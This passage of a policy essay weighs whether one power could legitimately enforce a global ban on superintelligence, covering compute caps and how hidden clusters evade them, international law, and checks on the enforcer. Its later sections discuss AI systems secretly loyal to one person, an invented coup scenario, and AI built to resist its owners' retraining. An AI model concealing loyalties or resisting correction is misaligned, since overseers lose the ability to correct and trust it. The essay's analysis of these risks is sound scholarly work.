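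Sixteen H100s would take two years to reach the forbidden 10²⁴ operations, so Scher and colleagues think people could safely keep clusters below that size. That works only while AI takes as much computation to build as it does today. If k is 3, then after three years of progress 3.7 × 10²² operations would achieve what 10²⁴ do now, and sixteen H100s could get there in less than four weeks. If k is 10, they could do it in less than a day.

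The coalition could respond by lowering the caps, but smaller clusters are much harder to find. Scher and colleagues think it is easy to find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably fairly easy to find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect it to become quite difficult below 100. A state that hid 1,000 H100s would now need more than three years for a run of 10²⁶ operations. After two years of progress with k at 3, it could get the same result in a little over four months. The first serious evasion is therefore more likely to come from a government or a well-funded company than from an individual working at home.

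Hidden groups might also divide the work among many clusters, each too small to need monitoring. Barnett suggests governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic between them. A competent state could perhaps disguise the traffic.

Because of these problems, the draft restricts research as well as hardware. The restrictions cover work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, work on training across scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Scientists could still develop AI for particular uses, such as diagnosing disease. Barnett thinks any ban meant to last more than a few months would need some limits of this kind.

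Enforcing them means monitoring people. The draft provides for interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, auditors inside high-risk organisations, and asylum for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. A determined government could monitor that many, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

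A single research idea could weaken a ban considerably. The transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about 7-fold, equal to roughly two years of algorithmic progress at the usual rate. Humans learn from far less data than present AI systems do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist. Scher and colleagues accept that a few people working on a different approach with ordinary hardware might escape notice.

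When they published the draft, they believed it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. It is probably less adequate now. Interviews with human researchers reveal much less when AI does a large share of the research, and Barnett warns that AI able to automate that research would make such restrictions far less effective. An enforcer that had won the race would start from an even worse position, because winning requires that kind of AI.

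The draft relies on governments wanting the ban to work and handing over their chip registers, employment records and suspects. A country that submitted under threat would have little reason to look hard for its own violators, so the enforcer would have to do more of the searching itself.

### When the chips no longer give people away

If training a superintelligence eventually took only a home computer, the enforcer would have to watch nearly everyone. Bostrom considered a similar case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asking what would have happened if physics had allowed anyone to make a nuclear bomb at home with some metal, glass and an electric current. Only a few people would want to destroy a city, but civilisation might not survive them.

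Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments have limited means to prevent crime or solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that at least some would act destructively. Cheap superintelligence would be worse than homemade bombs in one way, because its builder could cause harm without intending to. An optimistic amateur with a misaligned system could do as much harm as a terrorist.

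To show how far prevention might have to go, Bostrom imagined a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software checks the recordings for signs of forbidden activity, and officers step in when it finds any. He did not recommend that governments build it now. Such a system would also raise the separate problem of whether anyone could be trusted with it.

The enforcer might do better to monitor computers than to watch people with cameras, because someone training a dangerous AI looks much like someone doing any other work at a computer. It could require every new chip to have controls that block forbidden work. A study that Scher and colleagues cite estimated that controls able to withstand covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Since AI chips are typically in use for only a few years, most of the older ones would then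 gradually go out of use. This approach would be much less oppressive than a camera around every neck, but it would fail if people learned to train dangerous AI on the ordinary chips in phones and cars, or kept enough old hardware.

### Whether the ban has to be permanent

Supporters of the strategy reply, with good reason, that the ban doesn't need to last forever. If the winner has an aligned superintelligence, it can make the world safe from anyone who builds one later while the ban holds. It could find and fix software flaws before a weaker AI exploited them. It could protect people from engineered diseases with early detection, sterilisation and physical barriers, and build enough interceptors to stop drones and missiles. It could also expand its industry so far, perhaps into space, that a newcomer with equally clever AI would have only a tiny fraction of its resources.

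In that world, a hidden superintelligence would be a problem for the police and no longer a threat to everyone. If some technology proved impossible to defend against, the leader would probably discover it first and could ban only that technology. On this view, the need for a long ban on AI comes mostly from a failure to solve alignment.

The ban then only has to last until the defences are ready. Under the table's assumptions, an enforcer has about eight years if k is 3, or four if k is 10, before sixteen H100s are enough. A superintelligence that could do decades of research in a year might well meet that deadline, although factories would still have to make the equipment and people would have to install it. Countries that resented the enforcer might not let its machines into their hospitals and power stations.

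Scher and colleagues doubt that defences will be enough, because they think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology, possibly a biological weapon, will be catastrophic and too difficult to defend against. Even if defences eventually succeed, AI may be able to attack some systems before anyone has strengthened them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI will still pose risks after the first AGI has turned out well, since a later system could be misaligned or fall into the wrong hands.

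The first of these objections is weaker against a winner that keeps its lead, because the winner could ban the one technology it couldn't defend against. But it would have to detect anyone making that technology, while AI that could help them make it spread to ever cheaper hardware. The winner might be able to drop its ban on superintelligence only by replacing it with equally thorough surveillance of laboratories.

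The reply also assumes that the winner has solved alignment well enough to trust its AI with industry and defence. If it has, a few years of enforcement could be enough. A winner that relied on a weaker system would have no prospect of such defences, and k would continue to weaken its ban. A negotiated halt would face the same decay without a superintelligence to help, but it would begin before anyone had trained a model worth stealing.

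## By what right one power could impose the ban

To last as AI gets cheaper, a ban needs help from the countries under it, and they are more likely to help if they believe the enforcer has some right to give them orders. Being the strongest does not give it that right. Critics of the strategy often accuse the would-be enforcer of bullying, recklessness and hypocrisy together, but a remedy for one may not fix the others.

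### Consent, risk and double standards

The consent objection is that the people who would have to obey the ban never agreed to it. The imposed-risk objection is that the winner has to build a superintelligence before it can enforce a ban, and if the winner loses control of it, people die in countries that had no part in the race. The double-standard objection is that the winner keeps its own superintelligence while forbidding everyone else to have one.

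Any of these can hold without the others. A conqueror that dismantled its own superintelligence and lived under the same rules as its subjects would avoid a double standard but still lack their consent. If a parliament elected by the whole world voted to let one country keep a superintelligence, the arrangement would have consent but still be a double standard. A country that built superintelligence and let everyone else do the same would impose the risk without imposing a ban.

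An American race to superintelligence would impose most of its risk on foreigners. If the race had a 10% chance of killing everyone, the expected deaths would be about 820 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, and only about 34 million of them would be American. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Amodei, one of the people running the race, of a 10 to 25% chance that AI in general goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. They also note that Elon Musk has indicated he takes part because others would build superintelligence without him. They point out that governments take strict precautions against nuclear industry accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

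### What the law allows

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids "the threat or use of force" against any state's territorial integrity or political independence. An offer to a losing rival could therefore break the law if the winner backed it with a threat of attack, even if no attack followed. The Charter makes two main exceptions. Under Article 51 a state may defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", and the Security Council may order sanctions or authorise force against a threat to peace.

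Lawyers disagree about how early self-defence can begin. According to Middle East Eye, the legal scholar Marko Milanovic distinguishes three readings of the law. On the strict reading, a state must wait until an attack has happened. On the anticipatory reading, it may also act against an imminent attack. Some lawyers take this to include the last opportunity to stop an enemy that has the means and the intention to attack. On the preventive reading, a state may strike at a threat that has yet to take shape. Milanovic considers the preventive reading unlawful. So does Chatham House's *President Trump is making the use of force the new normal* (2026), which says a state may not lawfully start a war early on the grounds that the military balance still favours it.

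An enforcer would usually act preventively. Its best legal argument is that this is the last opportunity to act, because a rival that already had a superintelligence might be impossible to stop. But that argument requires an enemy who intends to attack, and a government that wants superintelligence to cure diseases does not intend to attack. If the worry is that the government will lose control of the superintelligence, the danger is an accident, and there may be no attacker.

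The same argument would help the enforcer's rivals. AI Frontiers argues that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, and sabotaging it as self-defence. If so, the country making the bid is the first lawful target. If the United States claimed a right to destroy Chinese data centres because superintelligence endangers everyone, it could hardly deny that China had the same right against American ones a year earlier.

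A state can sometimes excuse a breach of international law by pleading necessity. But under the 2001 articles on state responsibility, drafted by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, a state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the emergency. Nor can it use the plea to excuse aggression.

An enforcer that relied on hacking alone might avoid violating Article 2(4). According to the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, most cyber sabotage, such as corrupting a rival's training data, probably falls below the threshold for a use of force. Other legal limits on what states may do to one another would still apply.

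The lawful way to impose the ban by force is through the Security Council. A United Nations panel on global security concluded in 2004 that the Council may authorise force against even a distant threat, but that a single state may not decide this for itself: "Allowing one to so act is to allow all." The panel also found little international support for leaving security to one superpower, even a well-meaning one.

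The Security Council can authorise force only with nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on force. China and Russia could therefore veto authorisation of an attack on themselves, and the United States could veto any measure against its own pursuit of AGI. In April 2026 Russia and China vetoed a resolution on reopening the Strait of Hormuz that had eleven votes in favour. Its sponsors had already removed the authority to use force, according to Al-Monitor's *Russia, China veto UN resolution on reopening Strait of Hormuz* (2026). A regional alliance also needs the Council's authorisation, so a coalition of democracies could not avoid the veto by acting as a regional alliance.

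The veto disables the Security Council when great powers are in sharp conflict, and *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, cites a comparison of it to a fuse in an electrical circuit. The veto is useful here because a Council that could order an attack on a nuclear power might start the kind of war it was created to prevent.

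The panel's answer to impatient states was that a threat that is not imminent leaves time, by definition, to try persuasion or deterrence and return to the question later. That is reasonable for a nuclear programme that takes ten years, but less convincing if a rival's AI could go from harmless to unstoppable in a few months. Still, a government that can foresee such a rapid change years ahead has those years to seek a treaty or a mandate.

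Other governments may tolerate an illegal attack. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) describes a broad consensus among international lawyers that the attack was unlawful. Yet Canada and Australia supported it within hours, and the German chancellor said it was not the time to lecture allies. Israel's ambassador told the Security Council that the two countries had acted to stop an existential threat "before it became irreversible", as PassBlue's *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran* (2026) reports. A state enforcing a ban on superintelligence would probably justify an attack in nearly the same words.

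The scholars think two older ideas may be returning: that an illegal war can still be legitimate, and that no law can forbid a state to preserve itself. They find the second idea highly problematic because any state could abuse it. They also attribute some of the tolerance to the Iranian government's massacre of thousands of protesters that January. A government whose only offence was training a large model would probably get more sympathy.

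### The moral case for enforcement

An illegal ban could still be morally right. In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane separate legality from legitimacy, which they define as the right to rule. They think the Security Council is legitimate despite serious flaws, but they also think other bodies might sometimes legitimately authorise force when it fails to act. They were writing about humanitarian crises and attacks on democracies, but supporters of enforcement could argue that preventing extinction is at least as good a reason to use force.

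The strongest moral argument for a ban is defence of others. If a man in a crowded building is about to test a homemade bomb that he sincerely believes is harmless, anyone nearby may take it from him, even though he owns it. A project with a 10% chance of killing everyone puts billions of people in the same danger, and closing a data centre is a small harm by comparison. The UN panel accepted that sovereignty does not entitle a government to allow mass killing within its borders, though it left the decision to use force to the Security Council. A government surely has no better claim to endanger people in other countries.

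This argument does not depend on anyone's nationality or strength, so it also applies to the winner. While the winner was building its own superintelligence, it was in the same position as the man with the bomb, and by the same reasoning anyone able to stop it had a right to do so. The winner can reply that its system turned out to be safe, but other countries would have to take its word for this. They might reasonably want proof before accepting it as a judge of everyone else's projects.

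Supporters also argue that voluntary means have failed. Someone will refuse any treaty, they say, and waiting for unanimity lets the most reckless government decide for everyone. This is a good argument against a holdout that has rejected a fair agreement, but a much weaker one for a winner that never offered one. The UN panel wanted the Council to ask whether every non-military option had been explored and whether there were reasonable grounds for thinking each would fail. A winner that had turned down a rival's offer to pause, as the President does in the race ending of *AI 2027*, could not honestly call force its last resort, because its own decision to keep racing was one of the reasons voluntary means had failed. Its case would be far better if it had publicly offered to stop and accept inspections, and its rivals had refused.

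The third argument is that people would consent to the ban if they understood the danger. Doctors operate on an unconscious patient without asking because almost any patient would agree to be saved. Likewise, almost everyone would presumably prefer a ban on superintelligence to extinction. But doctors presume consent only when they cannot ask, and an enforcer could ask other governments at any time. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin observed that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. At most, hypothetical consent shows that the terms are reasonable.

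What people would be consenting to also matters. Scher and colleagues report that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientific consensus that it will be safe. Their signatures are evidence that many people would accept a ban, but the ban they called for would cover every developer, including the leader, so it would also have prohibited the race that gave the enforcer its power.

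### A ban may be right even if the race was wrong

The winner's record counts against the plan to race more than against the ban itself. A factory owner whose carelessness starts a fire may still break down a neighbour's door to put it out, and probably has a stronger duty to do so than anyone else, but he may not keep the house afterwards.

A little arithmetic makes the difference clearer. Let b be the chance of a catastrophe if a country does not race, q the chance that its own project causes one, and r the chance that a catastrophe still happens after it has won and imposed a ban. Racing reduces the overall risk only if

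q + (1 − q)r < b

If q is 10% and r is 2%, the left side is 11.8%, so racing makes sense only if the alternative is riskier than that. Once the winner has built its system safely, q no longer matters. The winner then has to compare the 2% risk under a ban with the risk of letting others continue. A 5% risk from letting others continue would be enough to favour the ban if its other harms were small. Someone could therefore oppose the race today but support the winner's ban later if the race happened anyway.

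The value of b also depends on what the country does instead of racing. If it does nothing, a less careful rival may take its place, but b might be much lower if it spends the years it would have spent racing on pressing for a verified halt. Supporters who compare racing only with doing nothing overstate their case.

### Whether a kind enforcer still wrongs those it rules

Philip Pettit, a political philosopher in the republican tradition, would object to the winner's power even if the winner were benevolent, forbade only superintelligence and otherwise left everyone alone. Many people would say that such a winner takes almost nothing from them, but Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) defines freedom as the absence of domination, where one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will. A slave with a kind master may never be whipped, but he still depends on the master's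 mood, and has reason to flatter him and censor himself.

On this view, an enforcer with a decisive strategic advantage would dominate every other country from the day it won, even if it never gave an order beyond the ban. Bostrom's singleton that works almost unnoticed would also dominate its subjects. A kinder winner would not help, because its subjects' freedom would still depend on it staying kind.

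Pettit does not object to coercion when the people subject to it control it. Someone who gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and asks him to keep it until tomorrow has no complaint when the friend refuses to return it tonight, because the friend is following his instructions. Laws can meet the same condition if the people who live under them share control over making and changing them on equal terms. A ban could therefore leave people free in Pettit's sense if they controlled the enforcer.

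A supporter of enforcement can use Pettit's theory too. A laboratory that could accidentally kill everyone, or could choose to rule them, would also hold power that nobody else controlled, so a ban on such projects removes one kind of domination while creating another. Domination also exists today, since a few nuclear powers can threaten small countries. But small countries can now look for allies and play the powers off against each other, which they could not do against an enforcer that nobody could resist.

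If extinction and domination really were the only choices, extinction would be worse, and the enforcer would have an excuse for wronging people. But it would still be wronging them, and it would owe it to them to try to end its unchecked power as soon as it safely could.

Buchanan and Keohane use a less demanding test, because they think the world often needs imperfect institutions. They look at whether an institution avoids serious human rights violations, acts consistently with its professed goals, and provides benefits people would not otherwise get. They also want it to supply reliable information, be open enough for others to hold it to account, and be able to revise its goals.

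A successful enforcer would do best on benefits, since few are greater than keeping everyone alive. It would do worse on integrity, because it would be forbidding superintelligence as too dangerous while building better versions of its own. Its secrecy about how its system works would also count against it, though publishing the details might help people evade the ban. Buchanan and Keohane call the Security Council legitimate despite its poor transparency, so a supporter could argue that the enforcer deserves the same leniency. But they would stop considering an institution legitimate if it kept performing badly and an acceptable alternative could do much better without excessive transition costs. The enforcer's moral right to impose the ban would therefore depend partly on whether a negotiated halt is feasible.

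### Pressure towards a deal that both sides want

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, has proposed a kind of coercion that would not end with anyone in charge. In *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), he imagines one great power seeing how advanced AI could make both sides secure by mass-producing defensive weapons and verifying what each side has built. The other power does not believe this or cannot overcome its own bureaucracy, so the first pressures it towards an arrangement that serves both.

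In Drexler's illustrative payoffs, each side gets 95 if both choose defence. A side that achieves dominance gets 100, and the side it dominates gets −100. If both try for dominance, each might end up with 100 or −100. With these payoffs, a state should prefer a contest for dominance to mutual defence only if its chance of winning is above 97.5%. Drexler values dominance only slightly more than mutual defence because he expects AI to bring enormous wealth either way, and he admits that this may undervalue the satisfaction of beating an enemy. If winning were worth 200, the threshold would fall to 65%.

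Drexler prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A threat is a promise to punish, while a warning describes consequences that would follow anyway. Telling Beijing that an arms race could destroy both countries is a warning. Telling it to close its data centres or face missiles is a threat of force, which Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids.

His proposal avoids much of the domination objection because both sides would keep their autonomy. He also says the weaker or slower side should be welcome to apply similar pressure in return, which no enforcer could allow. The pressure is still coercion, and the side applying it decides what is good for the other. That is tolerable while the other side can push back and dispute that judgment, but it would be much harder to accept from a country that had already won.

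### What would make a ban more legitimate

An enforcer could make concessions to those it binds, but most of them answer only some of the objections.

| Condition | Lack of consent | Imposed risk | Double standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared benefits | Makes agreement likelier | Compensates survivors only | Remains |
| A vote for those bound | Answers it | Answers it only if the vote precedes the race | Remains unless voters can end the exemption |
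| Prior authorisation | Answers it for those who authorise | Answers it if given before the race | Remains |
| Equal limits on the enforcer | Remains | Answers it if the limits apply before anyone builds superintelligence | Answers it |
| An end date | Shortens the wrong | Remains | Shortens the wrong |

Advocates of racing mention sharing the benefits more than any other condition. The philosopher Robert Nozick defended a similar condition in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined private protection agencies competing until one became dominant, and argued that it could forbid outsiders from enforcing their rights by risky methods, provided it compensated them for the disadvantage. This agency closely resembles an AI enforcer, but Nozick assumed that it had become dominant without violating anyone's rights. A power that had risked everyone's lives to win the race would not satisfy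 that assumption, even if it compensated them generously afterwards.

Voting raises the problem of who votes. A vote by governments would let dictators speak for their subjects, while a vote in proportion to population would give India and China over a third of the votes between them. Even the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts with only the United States and China on its executive council, though the council may admit others later. They argue that this reflects where power lies and makes the agreement easier to adjust. Most of the world could therefore also raise the consent objection against a negotiated halt, though countries could at least decide whether to sign.

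Buchanan and Keohane proposed a scheme for prior authorisation in 2004. A state that wanted to use force preventively would first make an agreement with a diverse group of other states and present its evidence to the Security Council. After the action, an impartial body would judge whether the state had told the truth and used proportionate force. States that had wrongly promoted or blocked the action could face penalties. Because a powerful state might refuse to pay, it could put money in escrow beforehand. If the Council blocked the action, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies under similar rules.

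Seven years later, the same two scholars were sceptical about letting a democratic coalition authorise force, and more sympathetic to "precommitment regimes", in which a country chooses in advance which other states may intervene on its territory and in what circumstances. Applied to AI, a country might agree that named states could disable any of its data centres that exceeded a stated limit. This would be real consent, because the country would be free to refuse when it gave it. Such an agreement would bind only the countries that signed it, and the states most likely to break a ban might be the last to sign.

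Equal limits would best answer the double-standard objection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also let a few states keep nuclear weapons while denying them to others, but those states at least promised to negotiate disarmament. Unequal rules can be fair if the difference is relevant, as when police officers may carry guns that other people may not. The winner would say that its AI is aligned and other countries' AI might not be. That justifies banning unsafe projects, but not a country's project that uses the winner's own alignment method and passes the same tests. To ban that project, the winner would need another reason, such as fear of what the country's government would do with an obedient superintelligence, and other countries could have the same fear about the winner. The draft treaty avoids this problem by capping American and Chinese training along with everyone else's. The United States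 would give up its technological lead under the treaty, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

Promising an end date is easier than defining one. A fixed number of years might run out before anyone had solved alignment, so it makes more sense to tie the end to an event, such as reaching the scientific consensus and public support set out in the 2025 statement. But someone would then have to decide whether that had happened, and if the enforcer decided, it could keep its power for as long as it wanted.

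All these conditions are worth more if other countries secure them before anyone wins the race. While the race is undecided, they can bargain and refuse. Afterwards, they might vote for the ban only because they are afraid to vote against it.

### Whether legitimacy makes enforcement cheaper

An enforcer with little interest in whether it is legitimate might still want its subjects to think it is. Buchanan and Keohane distinguish having the right to rule from being generally believed to have it, and argue that an international institution usually needs that belief to work well. An institution that people regard as illegitimate is more likely to provoke a backlash.

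The Security Council approved the 1991 war against Iraq, and other countries paid about 80% of its cost. It did not approve the 2003 invasion, and by early 2004 the United States was paying more than 80% of the cost. Two wars are not much evidence that the Council's approval leads other countries to pay. The 1991 war also reversed an invasion of Kuwait, and other governments may have paid more for that reason than because of the approval. The mild reactions to the attack on Iran in 2026 also count against any simple rule that unlawful force leaves a country isolated.

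Legitimacy probably matters more for a long ban than for a short war, because inspectors need local help and bombers don't. An engineer who thinks the ban exists to keep her country weak may help hide a cluster that she might have reported if she thought the ban protected her family. A superintelligent enforcer could make up for some of the lost help with better surveillance, but that would give people another reason to resent the ban.

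## Who would restrain the enforcer

An enforcer that depends on local inspectors and engineers has to keep some of their goodwill. But a superintelligence might do their work, and much of the other work that rulers have always needed people for. The winner of the race could then escape both checks that have usually limited governments: foreign powers strong enough to resist them, and citizens who could refuse to help.

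### Foreign powers that can't push back

Weaker states have traditionally restrained a strong one by arming themselves or forming alliances against it. An enforcer has to end this, because a country that could still resist the enforcer could also defy the ban. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrents would survive superintelligence, China and Russia would keep some power over the enforcer, but the enforcer would struggle to stop them from building superintelligence.

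In *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Rose Hadshar consider what happens if no such deterrent survives. They point out that someone in the first AGI project has to decide whom the AI obeys when its written rules are unclear or need changing, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. After a large enough intelligence explosion, the board might be able to disarm every army, stop anyone else from building superintelligence and take control of resources in space. It would then be a world government in practice, even if nobody had meant to create one, and it alone would decide whether to give up any of its power.

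MacAskill and Hadshar call this speculative. It requires AI progress to be very fast, to last a long time and to depend little on anyone outside the project. Until then, outsiders have some leverage. A government can take over a private company that is becoming too powerful, and other countries can threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment unless they get a copy of the model. A coalition of governments would be harder to threaten because it would have more military power and fewer potential enemies, and it might contain the whole chip supply chain. Its members would provide some checks on one another, but checks from outside would be weaker.

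### Rulers who don't need soldiers or taxpayers

Aschenbrenner fears that a foreign dictator could replace disobedient soldiers with robots, but the enforcer's own leaders could do the same. They could also replace the officials who run the state and the workers who pay its taxes, any of whom can refuse to cooperate today. According to *Liberty by Design*, most soldiers would never fire on civilians even under direct orders, and employees who go along with something illegal may still tell the public about it. Nobody designed these refusals as a constitutional check, and they disappear if machines do the work.

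Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, examines how a small group, or even one person, could seize a country using AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design, cyberattacks and political strategy. The paper identifies three dangers.

One risk is that a leader replaces people with AI systems that obey only him. A head of state is often already commander-in-chief, so he can plausibly insist that military robots follow his orders, and in a crisis there may be no time to argue about exceptions. He wouldn't need to automate the whole army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and some plotters needed only a few battalions because they could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

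Another danger is that an AI system could be secretly loyal to one person while appearing to serve the public, and could pass that loyalty on to the systems it helped build. Inspectors would have trouble detecting this if the developer's AI was much better than theirs. The last danger is that a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else, for example by winning elections, exploiting gaps in the law or overpowering the state's computer systems.

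In one of the report's invented scenarios, the American government puts all frontier AI development into a single national security project. Its director gradually replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer to him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse superintelligence, so he secretly makes every later system loyal to him, and nobody outside the project knows enough to detect it. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, military robots surround the White House. The director thinks he is preventing a disaster, and an enforcer would think much the same.

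Once in power, such a ruler would have less reason to care whether citizens prospered. Governments funded by oil are often less accountable to their people than governments funded by taxes, and revenue from AI could have a similar effect. Strikes would also lose their force because robots could do the strikers' work. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run but might cost less than $1 after mass production. The ruler could eventually replace even the allies who had helped him.

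An enforcer could solve alignment, the hardest technical problem in the strategy, and still become a dictatorship. Solving it may even make a coup easier, because a reliably obedient AI will obey a usurper too.

### One project or several

Many of the safeguards Davidson and colleagues propose rely on having several developers. They want armies to buy AI from more than one supplier, independent auditors to look for hidden loyalties, and companies to share their best systems with enough people that no small group has exclusive access. They also want legislators from every major party to know what those systems can do. An enforcer, however, wants as few people as possible to have access to superintelligence, because anyone with access might misuse it or let it leak.

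Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) asks whether Western countries should merge their AGI projects. Combining their compute might lengthen the lead over China and leave more time for safety work. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the model or blockading Taiwan. A single project might also be slower and more bureaucratic. It would probably be easier to guard, since it would have government help and fewer systems to protect, but it would be a more valuable target.

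A single project's effect on power is easier to predict. Competing companies have the expertise and motive to expose one another's misconduct, and they have to sell their AI widely to survive, because a competitor will if they don't. A single project would lack those pressures and would work more closely with the government, leaving fewer people in a position to object. A government could order the project to let many companies adapt and sell its AI, but it could later withdraw the order.

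Forethought's best guess is that merging the projects would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though it stresses that this is very uncertain. It had seen no robust plan for stopping a single project from ignoring its checks once it was powerful. This is a particular problem for the enforcer, since in *AI 2027* the United States regains its lead by shutting down five companies' AGI projects. An enforcer could license several projects at home and let them monitor each other, but they would have to be almost equally capable, and the government would have to be unable to take control of them all.

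### The republican case for acting early

The republican tradition behind Pettit's argument tries to prevent unchecked power by dividing it. *The Enlightened Absolutists* cites the Greek writer Polybius, who argued in the second century BC that Rome was stable mainly because its consuls, senate and popular assemblies could each check the others, so it didn't have to depend entirely on its leaders' virtue.

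The political theorist Daniel Deudney applied this tradition to relations between states in his book *Bounding Power*. People are insecure under anarchy, because nobody can stop their neighbours from attacking, and also under a ruler nobody can stop. Republics try to avoid both dangers by having the parties restrain each other. In a 2024 essay, *Bounding Superpowers*, Deudney and Devanshu Singh extended the argument to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote their view that superintelligence "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". Nobody could expect to restrain such a power once it existed, so the restraints need to be in place beforehand.

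Supporters of enforcement fear anarchy, in which many actors build superintelligence and one of them destroys the world, so they would put one actor in charge. A republican would instead want actors to limit each other. Plan A is closer to this, because the United States and China would inspect each other and each could still retaliate. A republican would also object to spreading superintelligence as widely as possible. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, governments, and free societies*, warn that AGI could push free societies towards a despotic state with vastly better surveillance, or towards a state that loses its authority to private actors with powerful AI.

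Before the race ends, a country may accept limits because it needs allies, fears an attack or doesn't know whether it will win. Davidson and colleagues hope that similar uncertainty will lead powerful people to support safeguards, since few of them can be sure that they would be the one to seize power. A country that has already won no longer has this reason to accept limits.

### Law and split control

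A country could divide authority over its superintelligence among the president, the legislature and the courts. Davidson and colleagues want no single person to command enough military AI to stage a coup, and suggest requiring several officials to approve major orders, perhaps with a judicial veto. But if an order needs approval from five of nine officials and the president appoints all nine, he needs only five of them to be loyal. The arrangement also depends on someone being able to enforce a veto that a leader ignores, which today would be the army or the police. *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* argues that if the head of a military research agency's AI programme decided to seize power, neither the president nor Congress could do anything about it.

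Law could still help a lot earlier on. Davidson and colleagues expect many would-be usurpers to be opportunists who would act only if power were easy to seize. Rules that deny them the opportunity might prevent most attempts, even if a determined leader could eventually remove the rules. That leader would also have to remove them openly, while other people still had the power to object.

### Shared ownership

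Allied governments might have more success in restraining one another. MacAskill's proposal, which Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) summarises, is modelled on Intelsat, which the United States and its partners founded in the 1960s to run a global network of communications satellites. In an "Intelsat for AGI", the United States would make the day-to-day decisions and other members would have real influence over a few important ones. Countries outside the project would share in its benefits. Limiting the allies' say is meant to make the plan acceptable to Washington and prevent bureaucratic delays.

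Intelsat's members agreed to an interim arrangement and promised to renegotiate it later, which they did. MacAskill and Hadshar want the same for AGI, because they think people will design a better permanent system after more thought and with AI's help. They would give each country a fixed number of votes, since a country might otherwise gain power by creating vast numbers of digital citizens. The number would partly reflect the country's size, because with one vote per country, about 100 small states would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States.

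They also prefer a coalition of democracies to a worldwide vote. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the coalition. They add that going from one ruler to 100 million voters multiplies the number of people with a say by 100 million, while expanding a coalition of several hundred million to all 8 billion people multiplies it by only about ten. This is a fair argument about the variety of views that would count, though the billions of people left out might not find it convincing.

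The comparison with Intelsat is weakest on enforcement. The United States couldn't run a worldwide telephone network alone, because a call to France needed a ground station in France. Its partners could therefore bargain when the terms were renegotiated. An AGI project also needs partners at first, including the Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines. But a superintelligence might help its owner replace them, and the owner could then decide how much their votes counted. Partners would be safer if they physically controlled part of the system, such as some of the data centres it needed, and if the United States couldn't quickly build others.

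### AI that refuses

The enforcer's own AI might be able to restrain it if no human institution could. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to follow the law, refuse to help with a coup and tell independent parties about anyone who asks for such help. They also suggest, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens. These rules could let machines refuse orders somewhat as soldiers can, and the safeguards could keep working after everyone else had lost the power to resist.

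Such rules are hard to write, because in a constitutional crisis each side claims the law supports it. A patient leader could also change the law first, or take a series of steps that each looked legal. The AI would have to refuse some orders that its commander insisted were lawful, and governments may not trust a machine to make that judgement.

The larger difficulty is that the owner can retrain the AI. Technical staff routinely adapt models for research, and any such training might remove the refusals. Davidson and colleagues therefore want security that holds even against senior executives. The developers could prevent retraining permanently only by building a system that resisted its owners, which Delaney suggested as a way to reassure China. Nobody could then correct a mistake the developers had made about the system's goals.

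### Commitments that outsiders can check

An AI built to leave foreign governments alone would reassure them only if they could check how it was built. Davidson and colleagues describe a simple tool that would help. Right after training, several parties record a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code calculated from its weights. If anyone alters the model later, its code will no longer match the one they recorded.

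A matching fingerprint proves that the model is the same one, but not that it was loyal to begin with. To check its loyalty, auditors would need access to the training data, the code and the code's change history. They would also have to account for nearly all of the enforcer's chips to know that it had no second, unrestricted system. The enforcer would have to accept inspections about as thorough as those it imposed on everyone else, and foreign inspectors would need some way to respond if it threw them out.

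### A handover date

The enforcer could also promise to hold its power for, say, ten years and then pass it to a broader body. A deadline would make it obvious if the enforcer broke its promise, but it wouldn't give anyone the means to make the enforcer comply.

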